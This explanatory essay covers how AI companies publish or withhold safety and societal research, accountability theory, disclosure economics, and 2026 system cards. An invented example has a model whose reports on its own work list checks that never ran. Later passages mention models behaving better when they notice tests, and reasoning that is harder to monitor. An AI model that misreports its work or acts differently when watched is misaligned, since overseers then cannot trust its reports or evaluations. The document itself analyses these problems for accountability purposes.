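# Published safety research, internal memos and the accountability of AI companies

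## What transparency, accountability and internal deliberation mean

Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. They also write about safety internally, in reports to committees, messages between staff, and logs of tests and incidents. Outsiders normally read only what a company publishes, so how far they can hold it to account depends on what accountability requires and how much of the internal debate is published.

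### Public documents and the internal record

The public document most closely tied to a product is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with o1, a model it released in 2024. Companies also publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for its estimate of the risk its models pose at a given time. Other publications cover societal research, which studies AI's effects on work, politics, mental health and other parts of social life. A subject can move from one kind of document to another. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks with formal danger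 thresholds but promised to keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

The internal record is everything a company writes for its own use about safety, including memos, staff messages, test logs, incident logs and minutes. Companies publicly name and describe some of these documents. According to OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on a model before release and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership. If a model reaches a danger threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The committee recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone they designate decides. Leadership can decide without the committee, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster",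 and the board can reverse the decision.

So a Capabilities Report is a plain example of an internal document, and the system card is its public counterpart. The two may contain many of the same numbers, but a committee reads the report before the decision and the public reads the card after it. (By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so these details belong to the 2025 version.)

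Companies sometimes announce that a document exists without publishing its contents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and it serves as a "publicly available summary" of another safety framework under the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Readers learn that such a justification exists but don't see one. Anthropic likewise announced in April 2026 that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

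Internal deliberation means the arguments, doubts and disagreements that precede a safety decision, such as a thread in which two engineers dispute what test scores mean. The internal record is broader because it also includes material that contains no deliberation, such as a log of the scores. Some deliberation happens in conversation and is never recorded, so even a complete archive would leave some of it out.

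### Accountability as a relation

Transparency means making information available to people outside the company. People often use "accountability" to mean the same thing, but Mark Bovens distinguished the two in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union. He complained that the word had become a "dustbin" for good intentions, and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

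Under the definition, the actor has to feel obliged to explain its conduct, so an organisation free to give whatever account it likes does not qualify. The actor has to explain itself to a particular forum, meaning the body to which it owes the account, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum has to be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate.

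Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one that the forum never uses, distinguishes accountability from a non-committal supply of information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) often has no power to punish but still obtains redress. Consequences can include fines or a ruined reputation, and a different body may impose them. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

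On this definition, transparency contributes to one stage of accountability, informing the forum. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite, but finds it insufficient because it does not guarantee that any specific forum will scrutinise what the government discloses. Anyone can read a system card on a company's website, for example, but no reader has a right to an answer from the company. If a regulator could demand the test logs behind the card, ask why the company set a threshold where it did, and fine it for a false statement, the same card would be the first step in an accountability relation.

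Bovens's definition of accountability also covers informal obligations, even self-imposed ones such as a voluntary audit, and he treats the media as an informal forum. A company that publishes a card by choice and then faces hostile questions from reporters is therefore partly accountable. He is more doubtful about interest groups and public panels, which often have no means of judging or sanctioning, and he leaves it as an empirical question whether they amount to full accountability. Advice before a decision falls outside the definition because an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards. Consulting an expert before a release does not by itself oblige OpenAI to answer to that expert.

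Writers on AI have adapted this model. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies it to AI systems themselves and finds that too often nobody can question or sanction them. For safety publications, the relevant actor is the company. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as a separate element, because a forum has to judge conduct against something. A safety framework can serve as such a standard, though an awkward one, since the company that has to meet it also writes it and can revise it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) connects the model to record-keeping and argues that any record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. This includes technical logs and documents on how the organisation reached its decisions.

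Bovens describes a practical difficulty that matters for AI companies, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Public bodies answer to at least five sorts of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), and each applies its own criteria. A private company also answers to its board and investors. One system card is unlikely to satisfy all of these forums, because a court asks whether the company broke the law, investors want to know whether it hid a risk to their money, and other scientists want to know whether its tests were sound.

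The other difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a release passes from testers to a committee, its chair, the chief executive and possibly the board. A forum can avoid this difficulty by holding the whole company responsible, or the person at the top. To treat people in proportion to what each did, it needs to know who ordered a step, who merely processed the data and who objected. That information is seldom in public documents but may be in the internal record.

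### Findings, reasoning and dissent

A company can disclose its findings, the reasoning behind its decision, or the internal dissent over it. Findings are what the tests measured. Reasoning is the argument from those measurements to an action, including why a score counts as safe enough, how much weight an ambiguous result deserves, and why the company rejected a delay. Dissent consists of the objections people inside the company raised and the answers they received.

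Most safety publications offer mainly findings, but some companies also promise to publish their reasoning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to publishing, for major releases, the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context, with redactions where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's risk reports are also supposed to explain why the company continues to develop and deploy its models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic redacts some information from these reports, such as details about its training methods.

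When a company redacts a report, the public version differs from the internal one, and an outside reviewer can examine the difference. An outside reviewer is a person or body not employed by the company that examines its safety claims, with or without access to the internal record. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a model counts as "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company deems the report significantly redacted. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

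OpenAI's list of public disclosures does not include objections or minority views. The company does promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning internally, to let employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and to track reports that someone has violated the framework. An objection could therefore be recorded internally without any regular process for making it public.

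Internal dissent is still useful when a company publishes its reasoning, because the company writes its public justification after the decision and for an audience, and the published argument may not be the one that settled the matter. A forum can start with an objection, which identifies the step in the argument that well-informed people found weakest. The objection does not show that the decision was wrong, since some people object to every release.

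### An invented release

The following case is invented. A company runs five tests on a new model before releasing it.

| Test | Result | In the system card? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a biological weapon | Below the danger threshold | Yes |
| Help with breaking into computer networks | Below the danger threshold | Yes |
| Resistance to tricks that get round its refusals | Bad: 30 of 200 attempts succeed | Yes, with a note that the company has added a filter |
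| Replies to users in a mental-health crisis | Acceptable | Yes |
| Accuracy of the model's reports on its own work | Bad: in 12 of 100 tasks the report lists checks that never ran | No |

Two employees object. One writes that nobody has tested the new filter in any language except English. The other wants to postpone the release until the team has repeated the fifth test. A manager replies in a memo that the software grading the fifth test is unreliable and that the team will rerun the test after the release. The company goes ahead with the release. In the system card, it reports four tests and says it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

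An outsider can use this card to compare the four results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework, criticise the methods as described, and ask whether 30 successes in 200 attempts should count as "acceptable". If she has access to the model, she can repeat some of the tests, and she might find the false work reports herself if she thinks to look for them.

She cannot tell that a fifth test took place, so she counts one bad result in four where the staff counted two in five. She also does not know that anyone objected, or that the doubt about the filter concerned languages, which would have told her where to probe. Some facts about a company's process cannot be learned by examining its product. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*: nobody can discover by querying a finished model whether its developer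 obtained people's consent to use their data.

Above all, she cannot tell whether the omission was honest, because the card would read the same either way. The grading software may really have been faulty, in which case leaving out a meaningless number is defensible, though the card could have mentioned it in a sentence. Or someone may have dropped the result because it looked bad. The internal record could help to settle this, since it would show the grader's error rate and whether anyone had doubted the software before the bad result came in. If the result was sound, the card is a case of selective disclosure, which means publishing true findings while withholding others that would change the reader's judgement.

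### From discovery to changed conduct

For a safety finding to change what a company does by way of publication, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The company learns something, from a test, an incident or an observation by its staff. In the invented case it learned about the false work reports only because somebody had built the fifth test.
2. The company chooses what to publish and when. The time between an event, or the company's discovery of it, and its report to those affected or to the public is the disclosure delay.
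3. Readers understand what the company has published. A rate of 30 in 200 means little to someone who does not know how hard the attackers tried.
4. A forum can act. Some body has the standing to ask about the missing test, and some means of making the answer matter.
5. The company changes: it repeats the test, repairs the filter, delays the next release or rewrites its rules.

A failure at any link stops the process, even if the others work. Shen and colleagues find such failures in laws on the disclosure of training data. A "specification gap" arises when a rule requires too little information to serve its own purpose, which is a failure at the second link. An "enforcement gap" arises when nobody makes sure that companies disclose accurately, so a forum at the fourth link may be using wrong information. An "impact gap" arises when disclosure doesn't lead to real change in developers' practice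 or the public's understanding, which involves the third and fifth links. Shen and colleagues write about data rather than safety tests, but none of the three gaps depends on what is being disclosed.

Events do not always follow this order. A leak or a court order can bring internal papers before a forum without the company choosing to publish them. The last step can also come first. Bovens observes that actors often anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies beforehand, so a company might repair its filter because it expects to have to report on it. An outsider would then see a card that reports no problem with the filter, and no sign that accountability had led to the repair.

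Some people think publication makes AI companies more accountable, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that greater transparency can advance accountability as part of a "trust but verify" approach. Critics say publication mainly protects a company's reputation, which the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, cited by Shen and colleagues, calls "transparency-washing". Others give credit only to disclosure that an outsider has checked or that the law requires.

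## How companies choose which safety and societal research to publish

An AI company can hold back a finished study for months, or never publish it, without anyone outside learning that it exists. Staff choose the question, gather the data, review the draft and set the publication date, and at each step someone can limit what the public will read.

### From question to publication

Aaron Chatterji, a Duke University professor who became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024, leads the team that studies economic questions at the company. He told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that the team divides its work into jobs and growth, the adoption of AI by businesses, and the economy after artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any mental task), as ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) reported from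 Portugal. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relayed reporting by the magazine WIRED. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes Lehane's job as shaping OpenAI's political strategy. He therefore has a professional interest in how legislators receive the economists' results. The reporting line gives him a say over the team's priorities, though it doesn't prove that he interferes.

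The company also holds the data. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Chatterji spoke to the Financial Times, according to tportal's *OpenAI tvrdi*, a Croatian summary of the interview. An outside economist can survey some of those people but cannot read the logs of what they asked. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reported that better data helps draw economists from universities to AI companies, along with total pay of up to $925,000 a year for senior researchers. Chatterji announced a database of AI usage called Signals in an interview for The Indian Express' *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, and OpenAI brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. This lets more people pursue research questions, though the company still chooses the economists and decides what goes into the database.

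Several departments may want to read a draft. Lawyers look for personal data and for sentences that a plaintiff could quote. Security staff look for instructions an attacker could follow. Policy staff think about how a legislator would read the paper, and communications staff think about the headline. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, complained that the company's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists more freedom to publish among his reasons for leaving, along with independence and a wish to work on industry-wide problems. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own review policies, but for him the limits had become too tight.

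A reviewer can usually keep a paper from the public by delaying it instead of rejecting it. She can ask for another analysis or hold the draft until after a product launch, and in the meantime the public has no more access to the findings than if she had refused. Delay may also leave less evidence in internal records, since nobody has to write down a decision to suppress anything.

### Good reasons and commercial reasons

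Companies should keep some findings internal. A report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon may contain the method itself. A study of how people in a mental-health crisis use a chatbot draws on conversations they never agreed to share. A result may also be wrong, as the manager in the invented release claimed about the fifth test.

Concerns about misuse and privacy usually justify removing only part of a document. A company can leave out the instructions for an attack and still report how often the attack worked, or publish counts of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Once engineers have fixed a security flaw, the company also no longer has that reason to withhold the details. A company that permanently withholds an entire study on one of these grounds should also explain why even a summary would be dangerous.

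Commercial reasons for withholding research don't expire in the same way. A company may want to keep a technique from its rivals, avoid a lawsuit, prevent a regulation or avoid an unflattering comparison of its product with others. Keeping a technique from rivals isn't improper, because no company has to share its training methods with competitors. Withholding research for the other reasons protects the company from people who might want the information for their own decisions.

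Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has withheld papers for both sorts of commercial reason, according to a Financial Times report of April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months before release, and that researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 transformer papers, which introduced the design behind today's language models. Such restrictions protect trade secrets and mainly harm rivals and other scientists.

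According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said that the company held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes comparisons unfavourable to Gemini, Google's main family of models, as banned outright. If so, this is selective disclosure that harms customers choosing between products. But the scientists said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which would have embarrassed a competitor. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers on security flaws, and publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said that its updated policies preserve its teams' ability to publish. Neither reply addresses the comparisons involving Gemini.

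### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research with negative findings, such as evidence of job losses. According to Futurism, the report relied on four unnamed sources, who said that at least two members of the economic research team had left over the matter. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his parting message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

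After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects. He argued that because the company puts AI into the world as well as studying it, people expect it "to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander denied that the company suppresses research. He told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covers disruption as well as benefits.

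The denial and the complaint can both be true, because a team can grow and publish more while its managers steer it away from certain subjects. Cunningham's record is mixed evidence. OpenAI did publish substantial work of his, including research he co-authored on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now employs him). eWeek and Gizmodo both cite the finding from the team's more recent output that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

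In April 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay that first ran in the New York Times, that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. Her sources named five subjects: AI's effects on the environment, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, how ChatGPT guides users' career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. An unnamed employee who had worked with Lehane said that Lehane would respond to papers on negative aspects of AI by saying the company would not release a problem until it had a solution. Lehane told Sun that he wanted economists on his team to inform policy instead of doing "niche" academic work, and compared this to doing applied rather than theoretical physics.

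Sun counted more than 50 interviews in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a newsletter post about the essay. But the sources for this claim list subjects, not titles or results, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI buried finished studies or never began them. Retellings have tended to lose that distinction. Saunders writes in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the essay, that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the projects, and Futurism had earlier turned Cunningham's "advocacy" into propaganda. OpenAI had published research on at least one of the five subjects. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper that Cunningham co-authored, reported that the early male majority among users had disappeared. Because that finding is favourable, its publication doesn't answer the charge of selectivity.

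The company's agenda has since changed. In April 2026 it published a policy paper proposing a shorter working week and a public wealth fund, which fits Lehane's rule that the company should present solutions along with problems. In June Chatterji named the post-AGI economy as one of his team's three areas, although Sun had listed long-run forecasting among the neglected subjects. tportal reported that when academics accused the company of publishing selectively, Chatterji replied that its economists were getting more reliable data and could study what is really happening, not only theories. His reply defends the quality of the published work but doesn't address the accusation that other work stays unpublished.

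Anthropic and OpenAI both want to be seen as responsible, and Kwon's argument deserves some weight for either of them. A company that announces a harm it is causing and does nothing about it looks bad, and is perhaps behaving badly. But a company that follows "no problem without a solution" as a rule for publication will withhold longest the problems it cannot solve, which are the ones for which outside help would be most useful.

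### Anthropic's societal impacts team

Anthropic's societal impacts team, led by Deep Ganguli, looks for "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and tells both the company's leadership and the public, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a December 2025 profile in The Verge. The Verge found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. *Anthropic's quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, also in The Verge, put the team at nine people in a company of more than 2,000.

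Much of its work depends on Clio, a tool that lets staff study conversations with Anthropic's model Claude without reading them one by one. In the method Anthropic described in 2024, a model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries and drops groups that contain too few people. A model gives each remaining group a title, and staff see the results as a map of topics. The Verge describes large clusters for video scripts, maths problems and web applications, and small ones for dream interpretation and disaster preparedness. Teams across the company also use Clio to check how well their safeguards work.

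Clio is relevant to the argument about privacy because it shows that a company can learn much from sensitive conversations, and publish it, without exposing the people who wrote them. For example, the team used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed. Anthropic published this failure of its monitoring, but the failure was easy to admit because the same team had found it and the company then acted on it.

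Two Anthropic papers from January 2026 had findings less comfortable for the company. One reported that a small but growing share of Claude's users let it make very personal decisions for them and often regret the result. The other reported that junior engineers who used AI coding tools, which are among Anthropic's main products, finished only a little faster than those who didn't, and showed less understanding of their work when researchers quizzed them afterwards. Sun, who reports both papers, concluded that Anthropic's researchers seem less afraid than OpenAI's to publish unfavorable findings along with favorable ones.

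Publishing has not given the team much power over products. Decoder's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), a summary of a podcast by The Verge, describes the team as struggling to make its findings directly influence what Anthropic builds. A product manager can agree with a paper on regretful users and change nothing, because the paper creates no duty to respond. In March 2026 Anthropic moved its teams on economics, societal impact and frontier safety into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. The move gives societal research a senior sponsor, but Sun's account of the institute mentions no authority over product decisions.

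The comparison with OpenAI needs some care because the evidence comes from different kinds of sources. Unhappy insiders supplied most of what is known about OpenAI's choices, while much of what is known about Anthropic comes from a profile written with the team's cooperation. Such a profile can show that Anthropic publishes some bad news, but not how much it holds back.

### What silence should tell an outsider

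In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a simple argument that withholding information should fail. Suppose that companies' quality at managing risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each company knows its own quality. A company can stay silent about its quality but cannot lie about it, and it wants the public's estimate to be as high as possible.

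If every company stays silent, the public can only assume that each one is average, at 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.25, and companies above 0.25 disclose as well. This repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing, a process economists call unravelling. If companies behaved this way, readers would be right to take silence as a sign of a low score.

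Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed. Suppose that publishing costs a company as much as a drop of 0.2 in the public's estimate, because it has to pay staff, give something away to rivals or invite lawsuits. Call the threshold t, so that companies below t stay silent. The silent companies lie evenly between 0 and t, and the public assumes their average, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets the same from either choice:

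t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4.

Companies below 0.4 stay silent, and the public rates them all at 0.2. A company at 0.5 discloses because it nets 0.3 after the disclosure cost of 0.2. A company at 0.3 would net only 0.1, so it stays silent and is rated 0.2. More generally, the threshold is twice the cost, and at a cost of 0.5 or more no company discloses. Burdensome internal review therefore matters more than it seems to, because each extra approval raises the cost of publishing, and in the model the range of companies that stay silent grows by twice that increase.

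Ronald Dye (1985) found another reason for silence, which is that some companies may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free again but only half of the companies have tested their risk management. Untested companies can't report a result, and they can't prove that they have none. The silent group now contains all the untested companies, a half of the total with an average quality of 0.5, and the tested companies below t, which make up t/2 of the total with an average of t/2. The average over the whole silent group is

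(½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (½ + t/2) = (1 + t²) ÷ 2(1 + t).

At the threshold, a tested company is indifferent between disclosing t and receiving this average. Setting the two equal gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Tested companies with results below 0.41 stay silent, and the public cannot distinguish them from untested ones. About 71 per cent of all companies are silent, and roughly seven in ten of those are untested and have nothing to report. The public therefore cannot punish silence harshly without being unfair to most silent companies.

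The result depends heavily on how many companies test. If 90 per cent have tested, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.24. A rule that required companies to run a test, and let outsiders know they had run it, would therefore make more bad results public even if it did not require publication.

Dye's model also helps with the ambiguity in Sun's reporting. In the model, a company that tests privately and publishes only good results gets an average rating of about 0.59, while one that stays ignorant gets 0.41. The company therefore does better by doing the research and then choosing what to publish. A company that avoids a study altogether must see some other drawback, such as the expense of the study or the risk that a bad result will leak or turn up in a lawsuit. If OpenAI did drop whole subjects rather than finished papers, the motive could be lack of interest, as Lehane's answer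 suggests, or fear of what the internal record would contain.

Both models assume conditions more favorable to the public than those in real life. They assume that companies can't lie, but a reader of a system card usually has to trust the numbers. They also assume that readers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the second assumption in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), in which one player could reveal or withhold a number that the other had to guess. The guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, and they guessed too high. They at least knew that a number existed, unlike the outsider in the invented release.

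### The subjects that companies write about

A count of published papers can show which subjects companies favour, but not what research they leave unpublished. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

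Corporate research increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. Strauss and his colleagues found large research gaps in healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and copyright.

A company with legal and commercial worries would leave roughly these gaps. A paper on addictive features could help a plaintiff, and one on copyright almost certainly would. But the pattern has innocent explanations too. Companies employ many machine-learning researchers and few doctors or copyright scholars, and their safety researchers joined to work on alignment. The count also doesn't show whether companies never ran the missing studies or ran them and didn't release them. Even Anthropic, which has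 a team devoted to societal impacts, has published about half as much on that subject as on alignment. Its *Societal Impacts* page lists 25 posts under that heading and 51 under alignment.

University researchers could fill some of the gaps if they had the data. For example, whether a chatbot misleads patients depends on what patients ask it and what they do next, and the company has records of at least their questions. Strauss and his colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers wider access to data from products in use.

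### Whether safety research is marketing

Critics say that safety research is a form of advertising. A serious version of the charge is that a company's published research can mislead even if every result is true and every author sincere, because the company decides which researchers to hire, what they study and which papers to publish. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu has said he hopes that AI companies aren't hiring economists merely to promote their views or amplify hype, Exame reported.

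Publishing a warning can also help a company sell its products. GDPval, an OpenAI test, compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and Chatterji said in June 2026 that recent models match or beat the humans in about 80 per cent of cases. That result may worry office workers and give their employers a reason to buy. According to the Decoder summary, Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts business and government customers, though the summary also describes the company's concern as genuine. eWeek reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Saunders, who is far more critical of OpenAI, still says Anthropic has built part of its brand on publishing bad results.

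Ganguli told The Verge that his team would tell the truth because it was right and because the public deserved it. Readers may or may not believe him, but more importantly, they can judge a finding without knowing the motive for publishing it. If junior engineers learn less when AI writes their code, that is worth knowing even if Anthropic gained admirers by reporting it. But readers can't tell from the published papers how the company chose which research to publish.

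Outsiders can judge a company's choice of which research to publish by what the company risked or gave up in making it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this idea, known as costly signaling, to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, financially or reputationally if it fails to keep its word. Such a signal is evidence that a company cares about safety to the extent that a company that didn't care would be unwilling to send it.

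"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, describes four kinds of costly signal that a company can use to make its intentions credible. The company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, incur costs that it can't recover, take on costs that continue over time, or make an up-front investment whose cost its later behaviour may reduce. The paper's examples include Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, which plausibly lost Anthropic a lead in the market. The paper describes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a weaker signal, because the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT drew attention away from it. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, reproached her for the paper because he thought it criticised the company.

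By this measure most safety papers are weak signals. A study of a problem that every model shares does its publisher little harm, and a warning that AI is very powerful may even be profitable. Anthropic's paper on junior engineers is a better candidate for a strong signal, because it gives customers a reason to hesitate over a product the company sells. But the damage to its business can't have been crippling, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the time Sun wrote in April 2026, a period that includes the paper's publication.

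A company could send a stronger signal by committing to publish a study before it knows the results. It would announce the study, for example on whether its chatbot encourages dependence, set a publication date, and give the plan to an outside party. Breaking the promise would then be visible and embarrassing. Everyone would also know that the company had run the study, so it could no longer pass for one with nothing to report.

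## What published safety documents say and leave out

Outsiders who cannot see how a company chose its tests can still check whether its published conclusions follow from the results it reports. System cards are best for this because they contain both the results and the conclusions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card on 22 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with one on 3 September, and that card opens with a short overview of the model's safety.

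### The argument in the Claude Opus 5.5 card

In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company draws these conclusions about the most serious risks:

| Subject | Conclusion | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Opus 5.5 has abilities relevant to making known weapons, but not to developing new ones | It differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and keeps several weaknesses that ruled that model out |
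| Automating AI research | It is far from replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers | Internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and outside tests are consistent with this |
| Misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | The company's risk report of August 2026 |
| Computer attacks | There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | Internal tests, on which it matches or beats Mythos 5.1 |

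Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company's *System Card* (2026) of that date describes it as one of two configurations of what was then Anthropic's most capable model.

On weapons, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 falls short of the higher threshold because it resembles Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already decided fell short. This reasoning holds if the earlier decision was right and the two models differ little in the relevant capabilities, and a reader has to go back to the earlier card to check either point. Such comparisons can also hide cumulative change. If each of ten models is only modestly more capable than the one before, the last may be far more capable than the first, even though no single release seemed to call for a new assessment.

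A company can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had changed its description of the higher weapons threshold. A model used to reach it by significantly helping people who want to build new weapons, but now has to substitute for scarce human experts, which is harder. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. The company relies on the newer wording in the Opus 5.5 card when it explains that the model's failures limit its ability to replace such experts. Anthropic discloses the change in a section of the August risk report, but a reader who compared only the conclusions of successive cards would miss it.

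For misalignment, the card refers the reader to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues from numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four claims support this one, and each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They concern experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and the results of the alignment tests.

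If the four reasons were independent and each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would divide the odds by sixteen. But if all four fail in the same circumstances, for example because models behave better when they notice a test, together they may be little stronger than the best one alone. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes. The report also predates Opus 5.5, so its argument applies to that model only if it resembles the ones the report covers.

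Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion, which is a weaker claim than saying they confirm it. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

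Anthropic reports some bad results too. It tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The tests left out the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through. In long conversations, the model did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's announcement to customers, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), instead begins its short paragraph on safety with the model's scores on the company's automated audit of behaviour, the best of any model to date.

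### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) consists of seven claims. Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better aligned. OpenAI now monitors all external use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The model behaves more carefully when browsing or doing office work, and it responds more safely in high-risk situations.

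Five of the seven compare Astra with Sol, the previous model. They show whether Astra is better or worse, but not how safe either model is. The overview also has nothing on biological weapons or on automating AI research, the subjects that come first in Anthropic's summary. OpenAI refers readers to the full card for more.

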